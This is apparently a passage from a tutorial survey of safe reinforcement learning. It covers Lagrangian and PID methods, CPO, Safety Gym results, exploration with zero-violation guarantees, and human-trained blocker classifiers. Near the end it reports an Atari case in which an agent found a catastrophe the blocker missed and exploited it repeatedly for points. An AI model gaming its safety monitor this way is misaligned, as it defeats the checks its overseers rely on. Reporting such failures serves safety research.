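Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, borrowed a remedy from control engineering. A PID controller (for proportional, integral and derivative) is a standard device for holding a quantity such as temperature at a target. Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, write the multiplier in this form:

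$$\lambda = \max\big(0,\ K_P\,\Delta + K_I\,I + K_D\,\partial\big).$$

Here $\Delta$ is the current excess over the limit, $I$ is the running sum of past excesses, and $\partial$ is the rise in cost since the last update, counted as zero if the cost fell. The three $K$s are weights that the designer chooses. With $K_I = 20$ and the other two weights at zero, this is the update from the table.

The proportional term depends on the current excess, so it disappears as soon as the cost returns to the limit, even though the accumulated sum is still large. In the van's equation, it adds $-0.04\,\eta K_P\,u'$, which damps the swings until they die out. The derivative term raises the fine while the cost is still climbing, including before it reaches the limit. Neither term helps with a van that switches routes completely, because no fine makes that van choose the right mixture of routes.

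In practice the benefit is less certain. *Saute RL* reports no significant difference between a PID method and an ordinary Lagrangian one, even after considerable tuning. On a task in which a simulated car drives to a goal, the PID method had an average cost of 13.7 during training, against 16.7 for the ordinary method and 19.9 for an agent with no constraint. But its worst cases were worse. One result in a hundred was 83 or higher for the PID method, compared with 64 for the ordinary one and 68 for the unconstrained agent. A method that limits conditional value at risk, the average over the worst cases, reduced the average cost to 1.0, and the paper's own method, which adds the remaining cost allowance to the state, reduced it to 0.2. These comparisons come from researchers proposing a rival method, so someone else might have tuned the PID weights better.

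### Constrained Policy Optimization

A Lagrangian method responds to violations that have already happened, whereas Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) tries to predict the cost of a new policy before the agent uses it. Achiam and colleagues built CPO on an existing algorithm, Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO).

The prediction relies on the advantage of an action, which is how much more reward or cost the agent can expect if it takes that action in a given state and then goes back to its current policy. Averaging the cost advantages over a new policy's actions estimates how much the total cost will change. The average should also use the states that the new policy will visit, but the agent hasn't visited them yet, so CPO uses the states visited by the current policy, $\pi_k$. If the new policy turns left at a junction more often, this estimate gives too little weight to the streets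 on the left.

The error is small as long as the two policies behave similarly, so CPO considers only policies close to the current one. These make up the trust region. Closeness here means the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far two probability distributions differ, averaged over the states the agent visited. The next policy is the solution of

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\big[A_r(s,a)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi_k) + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\big[A_c(s,a)\big] \le d \quad \text{and} \quad \bar{D}_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_k) \le \delta.$$

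$A_r$ and $A_c$ are the reward and cost advantages. Both averages are over states from the current policy and actions from the new one.

Solving this exactly is too slow for a neural network with thousands of adjustable numbers $\theta$, so CPO simplifies it again. It treats the reward and the cost as straight-line functions of $\theta$ near the current values $\theta_k$. With $b$ for the slope of the cost, the constraint becomes

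$$J_c(\pi_k) - d + b^\top(\theta - \theta_k) \le 0.$$

The trust region is an ellipsoid around the current policy, and the linearised constraint is a plane that cuts through it. CPO picks the point in the ellipsoid on the permitted side of the plane that gains the most reward. It then tests that point on the collected data and shortens the step if the estimated cost is too high.

Sometimes no policy in the trust region satisfies CPO's linear approximation of the constraint, usually because an earlier step produced a policy that violates the constraint. CPO then takes a recovery step, which ignores the reward and reduces the cost as much as the trust region allows.

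Suppose the van's trust region lets it change its share of short trips by up to 0.05 per update. If the van starts by always taking the long route, the share rises to 0.25 in five updates and stops there, and the van never breaks the limit. If it starts by always taking the short route, it needs 15 recovery steps to get down to 0.25, and the 15 policies before that all break the limit. CPO also finds the right mixture in a single policy. It calculates a new multiplier at every update, so no penalty carries over from earlier violations.

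Achiam and colleagues proved a bound on how badly one exact update can go wrong:

$$J_c(\pi_{k+1}) \le d + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon_c}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

The term $\epsilon_c$ is the largest change in expected future cost, in any one state, from choosing the action there with the new policy instead of the old one. The bound is very loose for ordinary settings. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\delta = 0.01$, which Gao and colleagues use, the extra term is 1,400 times $\epsilon_c$. If each step costs at most 1, the discounted total cannot exceed 100. With a limit of 25, the bound reaches 100 when $\epsilon_c$ is about 0.054, and from there it rules nothing out. The paper also gives an update that would satisfy the constraints at every step, but it moves too slowly to be practical when the discount factor is close to 1.

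To allow for the approximations, Achiam and colleagues added a safety margin. They trained a model to predict the probability that the agent would soon enter an unsafe state, and added that probability to the cost. In one set of tests, simulated robots earned reward for running in a wide circle but had to stay inside a narrower safe zone. In another, they collected apples and avoided bombs. CPO kept the cost close to the limit in every environment, and almost exactly at it in the two simplest. A Lagrangian method with the same trust region usually finished within the limit but exceeded it during training. Even without the safety margin, CPO came close to meeting the constraint.

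The same experiments show that results can be very sensitive to the size of a fixed penalty. For the four-legged robot on the circle task, a penalty coefficient of 1 produced policies with very high costs, while a coefficient of 5 produced policies that never learned to earn any reward.

### Projections, barriers and switching

Projection methods split CPO's calculation into two parts. *Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization* (2020) first takes the step that most improves the reward within the trust region, ignoring the constraint, and then moves to the nearest policy that satisfies it. A van at the limit would first raise its share of short trips to 0.30 and then go back to 0.25. CUP, a later method, also projects each update back into the feasible set but estimates rewards and costs differently.

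Barrier methods change the measure of distance between policies. C-TRPO, as described in *SB-TRPO* (Wagner, Kanwar and Ong, 2025), adds a term that grows steeply near the cost limit, so the trust region contains only safe policies. This depends on an accurate estimate of the cost, and C-TRPO still switches to recovery steps like CPO's when a policy turns out to be infeasible.

A simpler approach is to switch between objectives. CRPO improves the reward while the estimated cost is within the limit and reduces the cost otherwise. It tends to oscillate between the two, so a later version makes the switch less abrupt by combining both update directions.

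### Safety Gym and the 2019 results

Until 2019, researchers tested these methods in different environments and often judged safety by looking at learning curves. Ray and colleagues built Safety Gym as a common test. Its three simulated robots are Point, which slides and turns on a flat surface; Car, which has two separately driven wheels; and Doggo, which has four legs. The three tasks for each robot are reaching a series of goals, pressing a series of buttons, and pushing a box to a series of places.

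The robots must stay out of certain circles on the floor and avoid fragile vases, fixed pillars, wrong buttons and moving objects called gremlins. Each combination of robot and task has two constrained versions, one with more hazards than the other, which makes 18 environments. The layout changes at the start of every episode, so a robot can't succeed by memorising a route.

The experiments allowed an expected cost of 25 per episode of 1,000 steps, so a robot could spend 2.5% of its time in unsafe interactions and still meet the constraint. An agent that stayed within this limit throughout training would have a cost rate of at most 0.025. Ray and colleagues measured safety during training by the cost rate because it counts every unsafe event, including those within the limit, and can be compared between runs of different lengths. They acknowledge that a dangerous start may have little effect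 on the rate of a very long run, and that a run whose cost swings wildly can have the same rate as a steady one.

They trained each algorithm three times in each environment, with different random seeds. The baseline was PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a widely used algorithm that ignored the costs. The table gives the averages over all 18 environments, with PPO's result set to 1. "Violation" is the amount by which the final policy's cost exceeds the limit.

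| Algorithm | Return | Violation | Cost rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no constraint | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| TRPO, no constraint | 1.094 | 1.132 | 1.004 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.245 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |

Suppose PPO has a cost of 125 per episode throughout training, which is 100 over the limit of 25. PPO-Lagrangian's violation of 0.026 then means that it ends at 27.6, very close to the limit, while CPO ends at 84.3. But PPO-Lagrangian's cost rate of 0.245 means that it would have averaged about 31 per episode over the whole of training, which exceeds the limit.

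The Lagrangian methods kept their final policies near the limit but lost between two thirds and three quarters of the return. Some loss is inevitable, because the unconstrained agents earned part of their return by driving through hazards. Nobody knows how much, because the best feasible return in these environments is unknown. On Point, TRPO-Lagrangian kept 56.5% of PPO's return, which Ray and colleagues take as a sign that constrained algorithms can make progress when moving around is easy. On Doggo, PPO-Lagrangian's return was 0.0, and a robot can stay within the limit simply by not going anywhere. The unconstrained algorithms had learned to walk with the same robot, so PPO-Lagrangian's failure was in learning to walk safely.

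These results contradicted the 2017 results, even though Achiam was an author of both papers. Ray and colleagues infer that approximation errors kept CPO from meeting the constraints, and that Safety Gym was harder than the environments in which CPO had succeeded. They left out the learned failure predictor that had given CPO its safety margin, but that omission probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because in 2017 CPO had nearly met its constraints without the predictor. They tuned each algorithm by hand and warn that the results may not show any of them at its best.

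One likely reason is that CPO doesn't keep track of past violations. If its estimates keep making a step look safer than it is, it can repeat the mistake at every update. A Lagrangian method can make the same error, but it keeps raising the penalty on cost while the measured cost is above the limit, and the penalty eventually outweighs the error.

### Recent results with a limit of zero

Safety Gym's successor, Safety-Gymnasium, adds tasks, including some in which walking or swimming robots must keep to a speed limit. It comes with a library of constrained algorithms. Wagner, Kanwar and Ong used both to compare ten existing methods with their own, SB-TRPO, on seven tasks. They set the constraint limit to zero instead of the usual 25 because they consider any collision unacceptable for a robot that works near people.

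The older methods have problems when the cost limit is zero. A Lagrangian multiplier can only rise, because the cost is never below the limit, so the outcome depends heavily on the multiplier's starting value. CPO spends much of its time on recovery steps, which ignore the reward.

Wagner and colleagues give a small example in which this prevents CPO from finding the best policy. In effect, the agent earns a reward by entering a room, where one action is sometimes dangerous and another is harmless. The best policy is always to enter and then choose the harmless action. But as long as the agent has any chance of choosing the dangerous action, entering more often increases the cost, so CPO never raises the probability of entering. If the agent enters half the time at the start, it can never earn more than half the best return.

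SB-TRPO requires each update to achieve only a fixed fraction of the largest cost reduction available within the trust region, 75% in the main experiments. The rest of the step can go towards improving reward. To find the step, the algorithm calculates the best step for reward and the best step for cost, then mixes them.

Suppose the reward step would raise the cost by 2 and the cost step would lower it by 4. The update then has to lower the cost by 3. If $\mu$ is the weight on the cost step, the mixture changes the cost by $2(1-\mu) - 4\mu$, which equals $-3$ when $\mu = 5/6$. The remaining weight of $1/6$ goes to the reward step. For problems with finitely many states, the paper proves that an idealised version of this update converges to the lowest possible cost, and to the highest return available at that cost.

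Wagner and colleagues trained each method for 20 million steps with five random seeds. Besides the usual reward and cost, they measured the share of episodes without a single violation. They also calculated a "safe reward", in which an episode with any violation counts as zero. These are some of the results for the Point robot on the harder version of the goal task:

| Method | Episodes without a violation | Safe reward | Reward | Cost |
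|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB-TRPO | 68% | 1.6 | 2.4 | 18 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 47% | 1.3 | 2.8 | 42 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 79% | 0.09 | 0.11 | 17 |
| CPO | 86% | −1.3 | −1.5 | 9.3 |
| CUP | 15% | 0.95 | 7.2 | 110 |

CPO has the most safe episodes of the five but a negative reward, which on this task means the robot tended to move away from its goals. CUP reaches many goals but violates the constraint in most episodes. SB-TRPO falls between the two. Its advantage over PPO-Lagrangian in safe reward is small compared with the variation between seeds, but it has many more safe episodes.

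Nearly a third of SB-TRPO's episodes included a violation, and those episodes had an average cost of about 56. The average over all episodes was 18, which would have been well below the old limit of 25.

The results were better on easier tasks. When the Car robot had to drive in a circle without leaving a safe area, 99% of SB-TRPO's episodes were free of violations, and it earned a safe reward of 7.5. CPO was equally safe but earned only 0.96. On one speed-limit task, both methods reached 100% with almost the same reward. None of the methods came close to perfect safety on the harder navigation tasks. Wagner and colleagues suspect that rare cost signals and noisy estimates from limited data affect all of them, and recommend combining SB-TRPO with additional safeguards after deployment.

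Allowing the existing methods a cost of 15 didn't solve the problem. They became much less safe on the easier tasks while gaining little reward, and clearly less safe on the harder ones while gaining a modest amount. All of these figures describe policies at the end of training. Wagner and colleagues assume that training takes place in a simulator or another controlled setting, and don't address safety during training.

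### Underestimated costs during training

Gao and colleagues trace many of the violations during training to the safety critic, a learned function that estimates the future cost after an action. They argue that the critic systematically underestimates this cost.

Choosing the action with the lowest estimated cost favours estimates that are too low, even when the critic's errors average out for each action. Suppose two actions both have a true future cost of 10, and the critic independently estimates each at 8 or 12 with equal probability. The lower estimate is 8 in three cases out of four and 12 in the fourth, so it averages 9. The critic then learns from its own estimates of later states, so the error spreads to earlier ones.

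In several environments, the critic in both CPO and the PID Lagrangian method consistently underestimated the actual cost, averaged over 1,000 episodes under the current policy. This gives some support to the idea that CPO failed in Safety Gym because of errors that recur instead of cancelling out.

Their remedy, MICE (memory-driven intrinsic cost estimation), stores the unsafe states that the agent has recently visited. When the agent reaches a new state $s$, the method finds the ten most similar states in memory and adds an extra cost:

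$$c^I = \sqrt{\sum_{i} \frac{\xi}{\ell_i^2 + \xi}}.$$

Here $\ell_i$ is the distance between the compressed versions of $s$ and stored state $i$, and $\xi$ is 0.001. A stored state identical to $s$ adds 1 to the sum, one at a squared distance of 0.001 adds a half, and distant ones add almost nothing. The critic trains on the ordinary cost plus a multiple of this extra cost. MICE increases the multiple when the critic's estimates are too low compared with recent episodes, and reduces it when they are too high.

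Gao and colleagues combined MICE with CPO and with the PID Lagrangian method. They tested the combinations on four navigation tasks and four speed-limit tasks, with six random seeds, 10 million steps and a cost limit of 25. Their learning curves show fewer violations of the limit than with the original methods, and similar or better returns. On the speed-limit tasks, the average cost stayed within the limit throughout training. The critic's error moved close to zero. Gao and colleagues don't report cost rates, so the improvement is hard to compare with the Safety Gym results.

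Two experiments suggest that it matters where the extra cost applies, and that it doesn't work simply by making the agent more cautious everywhere. In one, replacing the extra cost with a constant of 3, 5 or 15 lowered returns, and the agent broke the limit more often with a constant of 5 than with 3. In the other, training two critics and using the higher estimate reduced the underestimation but didn't eliminate it.

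Gao and colleagues prove that the critic's estimates converge to the true values, but the proof assumes a finite problem in which the agent tries every action, including the unsafe ones, in every state infinitely often.

MICE can also detect a dangerous state only if it resembles unsafe states in its memory, and in the experiments the agent filled that memory by visiting unsafe states. Gao and colleagues suggest building the memory from existing data for self-driving cars, because collecting such experience with them is far too expensive.

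## Can an agent learn without ever breaking a constraint?

An agent that knows nothing about its environment can't explore it without risking a violation. Prior knowledge can remove that risk or keep it within a limit. Researchers have proved guarantees for agents that start with a safe policy, a model with known error bounds, or exact formulas for the constraint and the machine's behavior. Most of these guarantees limit how much unsafe behavior each policy produces on average, so individual accidents can still happen.

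### Why some prior knowledge is necessary

Suppose an agent driving a delivery van knows a long route to its destination, and a shorter route crosses an old bridge. The bridge is sound in one town but collapses under the van in another. The towns are otherwise identical, and the bridge shows no sign of weakness.

Until the van drives onto the bridge, it observes the same things in both towns. A learning algorithm with no other information therefore tries the bridge with the same probability in both, however intelligent it is and however much data it has from other roads. If it has a 95% chance of trying the bridge at some point during training, it has a 95% chance of finding the better route in one town and the same chance of wrecking the van in the other. If it never tries the bridge, the van is safe in both towns but always takes the long route, even where the bridge is sound.

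The situation is worse if the van has no information that the long route is safe. If one of two unfamiliar roads is fatal, there are two possible towns, which differ in which road is the fatal one. Any rule for choosing which road to try first has at least a 50% chance of disaster in one of those towns.

In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) make the same point about safe exploration in general. They write that the problem is ill-posed without prior knowledge, because nobody can certify any policy as safe without assuming something about how the environment behaves.

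The argument fails if the agent can tell the towns apart in advance. If bridges always sag before they break, the van can edge forward and measure the sag. A posted weight limit or a supervisor who knows the bridge would also work. The argument also assumes that no accident is acceptable. A limit on expected cost allows some risk, which an agent with a safe fallback policy can use to explore.

### Starting from a known safe policy

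Suppose the designer already has a safe policy, here called the baseline, such as always taking the long route. Before each episode the agent draws lots. With probability $q$ it runs an untested policy for the whole episode, and otherwise it runs the baseline. If the baseline has an expected cost of $c_0$ and the untested policy costs at most $u$, the lottery as a whole stays within the limit $d$ when

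$$(1-q)\,c_0 + q\,u \le d, \qquad \text{so} \qquad q \le \frac{d-c_0}{u-c_0}.$$

An accident counts as one unit of cost, so an untested route has a cost of at most 1 per trip. With an accident-free baseline and a limit of 0.05, the van can take the untested route on at most 5% of its trips. If the baseline has a cost of 0.03, that share drops to about 2%. If the baseline's cost equals the limit, the van can't explore at all, so these methods require a baseline with a cost strictly below the limit.

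The share grows as the van collects data, because it no longer has to assume the worst about the new route. With an accident-free baseline:

| Highest plausible cost of the new route | Largest share of trips on it |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 0.5 | 10% |
| 0.2 | 25% |
| 0.1 | 50% |
| 0.05 or less | 100% |

If the new route is the short one from the earlier example, with a 0.2 probability of an accident, the estimate eventually settles near 0.2 and the share near 25%. A 25% share is the best policy for the van under this limit, and the van approaches it from below without exceeding the limit.

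If the new route is perfectly safe, the van can prove it fairly quickly. After $n$ trips without an accident, the highest accident rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence is $1 - 0.05^{1/n}$, or roughly $3/n$. It takes 59 clean trips to bring this down to 0.05. At a fixed share of 5%, those 59 trips would take 1,180 trips in total. If the share grows after every clean trip, they take about 215. (A full algorithm needs somewhat wider bounds, because they have to hold at every check and not just at one.)

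In *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Shu and colleagues (2026) use this lottery for problems with several rewards, such as speed and fuel economy. Their algorithm picks a promising candidate policy, calculates the highest cost it could have given the data, and sets the odds between the candidate and the baseline accordingly. They prove that, with high probability, every policy the agent runs has "zero constraint violation", meaning that the expected cost of the lottery never exceeds the limit. In the worst case, every trip on the untested route ends in an accident, so the van crashes on one trip in twenty, which still counts as zero violation. Under a hard constraint, $d$ would be zero and the van could never take the untested route.

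### Optimism about reward, pessimism about cost

An agent choosing between two routes for a van only has to decide how often to try the other route. In a larger problem, it also has to decide which of many untested policies is worth trying. *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) presents OptPess-LP, an algorithm that makes both decisions.

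The algorithm counts how often the agent has taken each action in each state, and estimates the rewards, costs and transition probabilities from those visits. It adds a margin to each estimated reward, which makes rarely tried actions look attractive, and a margin to each estimated cost, which makes them look dangerous. Both margins shrink with the square root of the number of visits, so quadrupling the visits halves them. Before each episode, a linear program finds the policy with the highest optimistic return among those whose pessimistic cost is within the limit. At the start there may be no such policy, so the agent runs the baseline until the baseline's pessimistic cost has fallen to halfway between its true cost and the limit.

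The guarantee applies to problems with finitely many states and actions and a fixed number of steps per episode, $H$. The agent must know a strictly safe baseline policy and its expected cost, although Liu and colleagues also show how to relax the need to know the cost. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every policy used during training has an expected cost within the limit.

Liu and colleagues measure what the agent loses by its regret, which is the sum over all episodes of the gap between the best feasible return and the return of the policy the agent ran. Over $K$ episodes, with $|S|$ states and $|A|$ actions, the regret grows at most in proportion to

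$$\frac{H^3}{d-c_0}\sqrt{|S|^3\,|A|\,K},$$

leaving out logarithms and a term that doesn't depend on $K$. Because of the square root, the average loss per episode shrinks towards zero as training goes on.

DOPE, which Bura and colleagues published in 2022, also combines optimism with pessimism. Li and colleagues list it among the methods that keep every policy within the limit when a strictly safe policy is known in advance.

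### What strict safety costs in data

Earlier optimistic algorithms, which allow violations during training, have regret bounds with $H^2$ where the bound for strict safety has $H^3/(d-c_0)$. The strict bound is larger by a factor of $H/(d-c_0)$. For the van, which makes one decision per trip and has a baseline 0.05 below the limit, the factor is 20. The van would need 400 times as many trips to guarantee the same average loss per trip, because the guaranteed average loss falls with the square root of the number of trips.

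A baseline whose cost is close to the limit makes this much worse. Li and colleagues prove a bound in which one error term grows with the square of $1/(d-c_0)$. If the van's baseline had a cost of 0.03 instead of 0, this term would be 6.25 times larger, and the agent would need about 39 times as many episodes to bring it back to the same size.

The constants are also large. Suppose the designer plans a million trips and accepts a 5% chance that the guarantee fails. With these numbers, the formulas for OptPess-LP keep the van on the long route for about its first 130,000 trips. Li and colleagues have a version for baselines of unknown cost, which runs one until the baseline's record is good enough. Under the same conditions, that takes about 33,000 accident-free trips.

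These figures are far above the 215 trips in the simple calculation, mainly because the proofs use general-purpose confidence bounds that shrink with the square root of the number of trips. The simple calculation relied on a record with no accidents, for which the plausible accident rate falls in proportion to the number of trips. The regret bounds are also upper limits, so the reward actually lost to strict safety may be much lower. Neither paper settles this by experiment. Li and colleagues present only theory, and Liu and colleagues consider small problems in which an agent can list every state.

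### Do safe episodes make up for unsafe ones?

When nobody knows a safe policy, some violations are unavoidable, and the question becomes how many. Papers answer it with two different sums. One adds up the excess over the limit and lets safe episodes cancel unsafe ones:

$$\max\Big(0,\ \sum_{k=1}^{K} \big(J_c(\pi_k) - d\big)\Big).$$

The other counts every breach in full:

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} \max\big(0,\ J_c(\pi_k) - d\big).$$

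When the Lagrangian van cycled between its routes, one policy in each cycle was 0.15 over the limit and three were 0.05 under it. If the three under the limit can cancel out the one over it, the total violation per cycle is zero, but otherwise the total grows by 0.15 every cycle for as long as training lasts.

Liu and colleagues' second algorithm assumes the agent knows that a safe policy exists and how far below the limit it is, but not which policy it is. The algorithm subtracts a safety margin from the limit and reduces the margin as training proceeds. Its total violation stays below a fixed bound however long training lasts, whereas in earlier methods the bound grew with the square root of the number of episodes. However, the total allows cancellation, so cautious episodes late in training can offset dangerous ones at the start, although they don't undo any harm already done.

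Li and colleagues prove a fixed bound on total violation without letting safe episodes offset unsafe ones. Their agent first searches for a safe policy, and may break the limit while doing so. After that, every policy it uses stays within the limit. The bound doesn't grow with the length of training, but it can still be large. For a small problem with ten states, two actions, ten steps per episode and a safe policy one unit below the limit, the formula for the length of the search phase gives about 2 million episodes, before logarithms and constant factors.

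### Using smoothness to enlarge a safe set

Counting visits to each state doesn't work for a robot arm, which never returns to exactly the same position. The agent has to infer the danger of new situations from similar ones. To do this safely, it has to know how quickly danger can change as the situation changes.

Suppose a car is learning how fast it can take a bend. At 40 km/h it uses 50% of the available grip, and the designer knows that each extra km/h uses at most 2 percentage points more. The car can therefore safely test any speed up to 65 km/h. If it uses 75% of its grip at 65, the safe range extends to 77.5. If it uses 90% at 77.5, the range extends to 82.5. The steps get smaller as the car approaches its limit without crossing it. This is a hard guarantee only if the 2-point maximum is correct, and a patch of ice in the bend would make it wrong.

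Researchers often use a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives a prediction and a margin of error for every untested input. A formula called the kernel specifies how strongly nearby inputs resemble each other. The margin is small near existing data and grows with distance from it. A policy belongs to the safe set if its cost stays within the limit even at the pessimistic end of the margin. The safe set grows as new data shrink the margins.

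An agent that only looks for high reward can get stuck within the set of policies it initially knows are safe. Sometimes it has to test an unpromising policy near the edge of that set to establish that a better policy beyond it is safe. It may also never reach some safe policies because unsafe ones lie in between. For example, a car can safely pass an obstacle on the left or the right, but gradually changing from one policy to the other requires trying policies that hit the obstacle. If the agent starts by passing on the left and can move only between neighbouring safe policies, it may never learn to pass on the right.

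Early methods of this kind worked only on small problems. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) reports that these methods typically adjusted a few settings of a controller and ignored the sequence of decisions. A 2017 extension to continuous control required someone to reset the system by hand at every time step.

### Falling back on a cautious policy

Wendl and colleagues' method, SOOPER, combines a learned model with a cautious policy from a simulator or past data. It decides at every step, rather than once per episode, whether to use the cautious policy.

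Before each action, the method estimates the future cost if the agent takes that action and then switches to the cautious policy. This pessimistic estimate includes a penalty for states where the model's predictions are uncertain. The method adds the estimate to the cost so far in the episode. If the total is below the limit, the agent takes the action. Otherwise, the cautious policy takes over. Suppose, ignoring discounting, that the limit is 25, the cost so far is 10 and the predicted future cost is 12. With an uncertainty penalty of 2, the total is 24 and the agent can take the action. With a penalty of 4, the total is 26 and the cautious policy takes over.

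The agent improves by practising inside the learned model. A practice run ends as soon as the cautious policy would have taken over, and the agent receives a low estimate of the reward that policy would have earned from there. The agent therefore learns to avoid triggering the cautious policy whenever it can do better safely. It also earns a bonus for visiting states where the model is uncertain.

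Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the expected discounted cost is within the limit in every episode. They also prove an upper bound on the regret, which grows more slowly than the number of episodes as long as the environment isn't too complex for the model. The proof assumes a calibrated model, one whose margins of error contain the true behaviour of the environment, and known bounds on how quickly that behaviour and the costs can change. It also assumes that, from every state, the cautious policy has an expected future cost no higher than that of the best feasible policy. This last assumption is strong because a policy that drives slowly and safely from the depot may be unable to recover a car that is already sliding, and exploration can lead to such states.

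In simulation, the researchers trained cautious policies under slightly wrong dynamics and then continued training under the true ones. SOOPER's measured cost stayed within the limit throughout training on all five tasks, with each measurement normally averaged over 128 trajectories. On each task, it performed at least about as well as any other method that stayed within the limit. It also worked on a task with camera images as input, and on a small remote-controlled race car that had to drive around three tyres. The car's return roughly doubled compared with the cautious policy, and its cost stayed within the limit during training.

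### Testing policies on many sampled models

A pessimistic method would ideally check a policy against the worst model consistent with the data, but finding that model is usually intractable. SOOPER uses an uncertainty penalty instead. SBSRL, an algorithm by Vignola and colleagues, draws several complete models at random from a Gaussian process and accepts a policy only if its expected cost is within a tightened limit in every one. As data arrive, the algorithm trims the parts of each model that the data rule out.

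This is safe if at least one sampled model is close enough to the real environment. Suppose a sampled model can differ from reality by up to $\zeta$ in each of $n$ state variables. The required tightening is then

$$\Delta = \zeta\,\sqrt{n}\;\frac{T^2 C_{\max}}{\sigma},$$

where $T$ is the number of steps in an episode, $C_{\max}$ is the largest cost per step and $\sigma$ is the size of the random noise. With four state variables, 100 steps, a maximum cost of 1 and noise of 0.1, tightening the limit by one unit allows a model error of only 0.000005. Random draws rarely come that close. If one draw in 500 million did, 95% confidence of having a good one would take about 1.5 billion draws. Vignola and colleagues acknowledge that the required number can be large, and report that far fewer samples are enough in practice. Experiments with fewer samples are outside the guarantee, though.

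To make the agent explore, SBSRL requires each new policy to pass through states with at least a certain total uncertainty. If the policy with the best predicted return already does so, the requirement changes nothing. Training stops when no safe policy can meet the requirement any longer, since there is then little left to learn. The paper proves that training stops after a finite number of episodes, that every policy up to that point has an expected cost within the limit, and that the final policy is nearly as good as the best one the agent could reach through a continuous series of safe policies. At least one policy must be safe from the start under every model that fits the prior knowledge.

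Vignola and colleagues tested the method on two standard simulated tasks, swinging up a pendulum and a pole on a cart. The method stayed within the limit at every iteration and came close to the best return. A version that checked policies only against the average model broke the limit on both tasks. The researchers also tested the method on a race car, starting from a policy trained on recorded drives and measuring cost as the kinetic energy lost in collisions. The method improved on the starting policy and stayed within the limit, while checking only the average prediction led to higher costs during training.

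Both race cars used a group of neural networks instead of a Gaussian process and treated disagreement among the networks as uncertainty. The networks aren't guaranteed to disagree whenever they are wrong, so the theorems don't strictly apply to the cars. The experiments were also small, with five training runs for SOOPER and three for SBSRL. By the calculation used for the van's clean trips, even five runs without a violation are compatible with a 45% chance of a violation in the next run.

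### Known constraints and known dynamics

Engineers sometimes know exactly which states are unsafe. For a robot arm, the joint limits and the edge of a table are fixed, and equations describe how the arm moves. *Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Magliano, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses this knowledge to enforce constraints at every time step.

They build on a method called ATACOM (acting on the tangent space of the constraint manifold). It converts each command from the learning agent into one that can't carry the robot across a boundary. Suppose a mallet moves along a line towards a wall, and $\mu$ is its distance from the wall. In the simplest case, where the agent controls the speed directly, ATACOM changes a commanded speed $u$ to

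$$u_{\text{safe}} = \frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{1+\alpha^2}}\;u, \qquad \alpha = e^{\beta\mu} - 1.$$

The designer chooses $\beta$, and a lower value gives a wider safety margin. With $\beta = 4$ per metre, the mallet keeps almost its full speed at one metre from the wall, 44% of it at 10 centimetres, 4% at one centimetre and none at the wall. In more than one dimension, the method slows movement towards the wall but leaves movement along it free. It also compensates for the robot's momentum and pushes the robot back if it has crossed a boundary.

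The formula slows the mallet in both directions, so a mallet near the wall can hardly move away from it. Magliano and colleagues fix this by calculating whether a command would bring the robot closer to each boundary, then switching off the constraints it is moving away from before applying the conversion. This keeps ATACOM's safety guarantee, which requires a perfect model of the robot and perfect knowledge of the constraints. "Zero violation" here would be a hard constraint, meaning that the robot never crosses a boundary at any step.

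The change was tested in simulation with 15 random seeds, on two kinds of robot arm playing air hockey and on a drone following a target around an obstacle. Agents learned faster than with the original ATACOM and usually performed better by the end. Violations were mostly lower or about the same, except early in training, when the looser method allowed more movement. They were close to zero with both versions, but not exactly zero.

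In air hockey, Magliano and colleagues attribute the remaining violations to an inaccurate model. The safety calculation works with joint velocities, but a separate controller turns these into motor torques. The model includes neither the controller nor the torques, so the arm doesn't move exactly as modelled. If it responded 20 milliseconds late while moving at one metre per second, it would travel two centimetres further than planned, which is enough to cross a boundary one centimetre away. The new method allows faster strokes, which increase the error.

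Another version of ATACOM learns the constraints from data when nobody can write them down, but this brings back violations early in training. The agent starts with a warm-up phase in which it acts without constraints, because it has no data yet to learn them from. On one air hockey task, Magliano and colleagues removed the warm-up, fixed the safety threshold in advance and had the agent learn the constraint directly instead of predicting future violations. The agent learned faster and broke the constraint less, mostly because it spent less time acting unsafely at the start.

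## Can a classifier trained on human decisions block unsafe actions?

People can often recognise a dangerous action even when they couldn't define it with a formula. A driving instructor, for example, brakes before a collision without calculating anything. A classifier (a program that sorts cases into categories) might learn from enough of these decisions to intervene in the instructor's place. It could then protect an agent that starts with no safe policy and no model of its environment.

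The best-known test of this idea used three Atari games. The classifier blocked every catastrophe in two of them, where the danger was easy to recognise. In the third, the agent found a way to die that the classifier didn't recognise and used it repeatedly to earn extra points.

### How the scheme works

Saunders and colleagues call their scheme human intervention reinforcement learning (HIRL). During the agent's early training, a person checks every action before it takes effect. Acceptable actions go through. If an action is catastrophic, the person replaces it with a safe one, and the agent receives a penalty in place of its reward. An action counts as catastrophic if the person considers it unacceptable under any circumstances, even at the start of training. The scheme has no formal definition of a catastrophe.

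The computer records each state and proposed action, along with whether the person blocked it. The researchers then pause training and fit a neural network, called the blocker, to these records. The blocker gives each proposed action a score between 0 and 1 and stops any action that scores above a threshold.

A low threshold catches more catastrophes but also stops more safe actions. Saunders and colleagues consider a missed catastrophe much worse than a false alarm, so they suggest starting with a very low threshold and raising it until the agent can learn the task. Once the blocker does well on labelled examples held back from its training, it permanently replaces the person.

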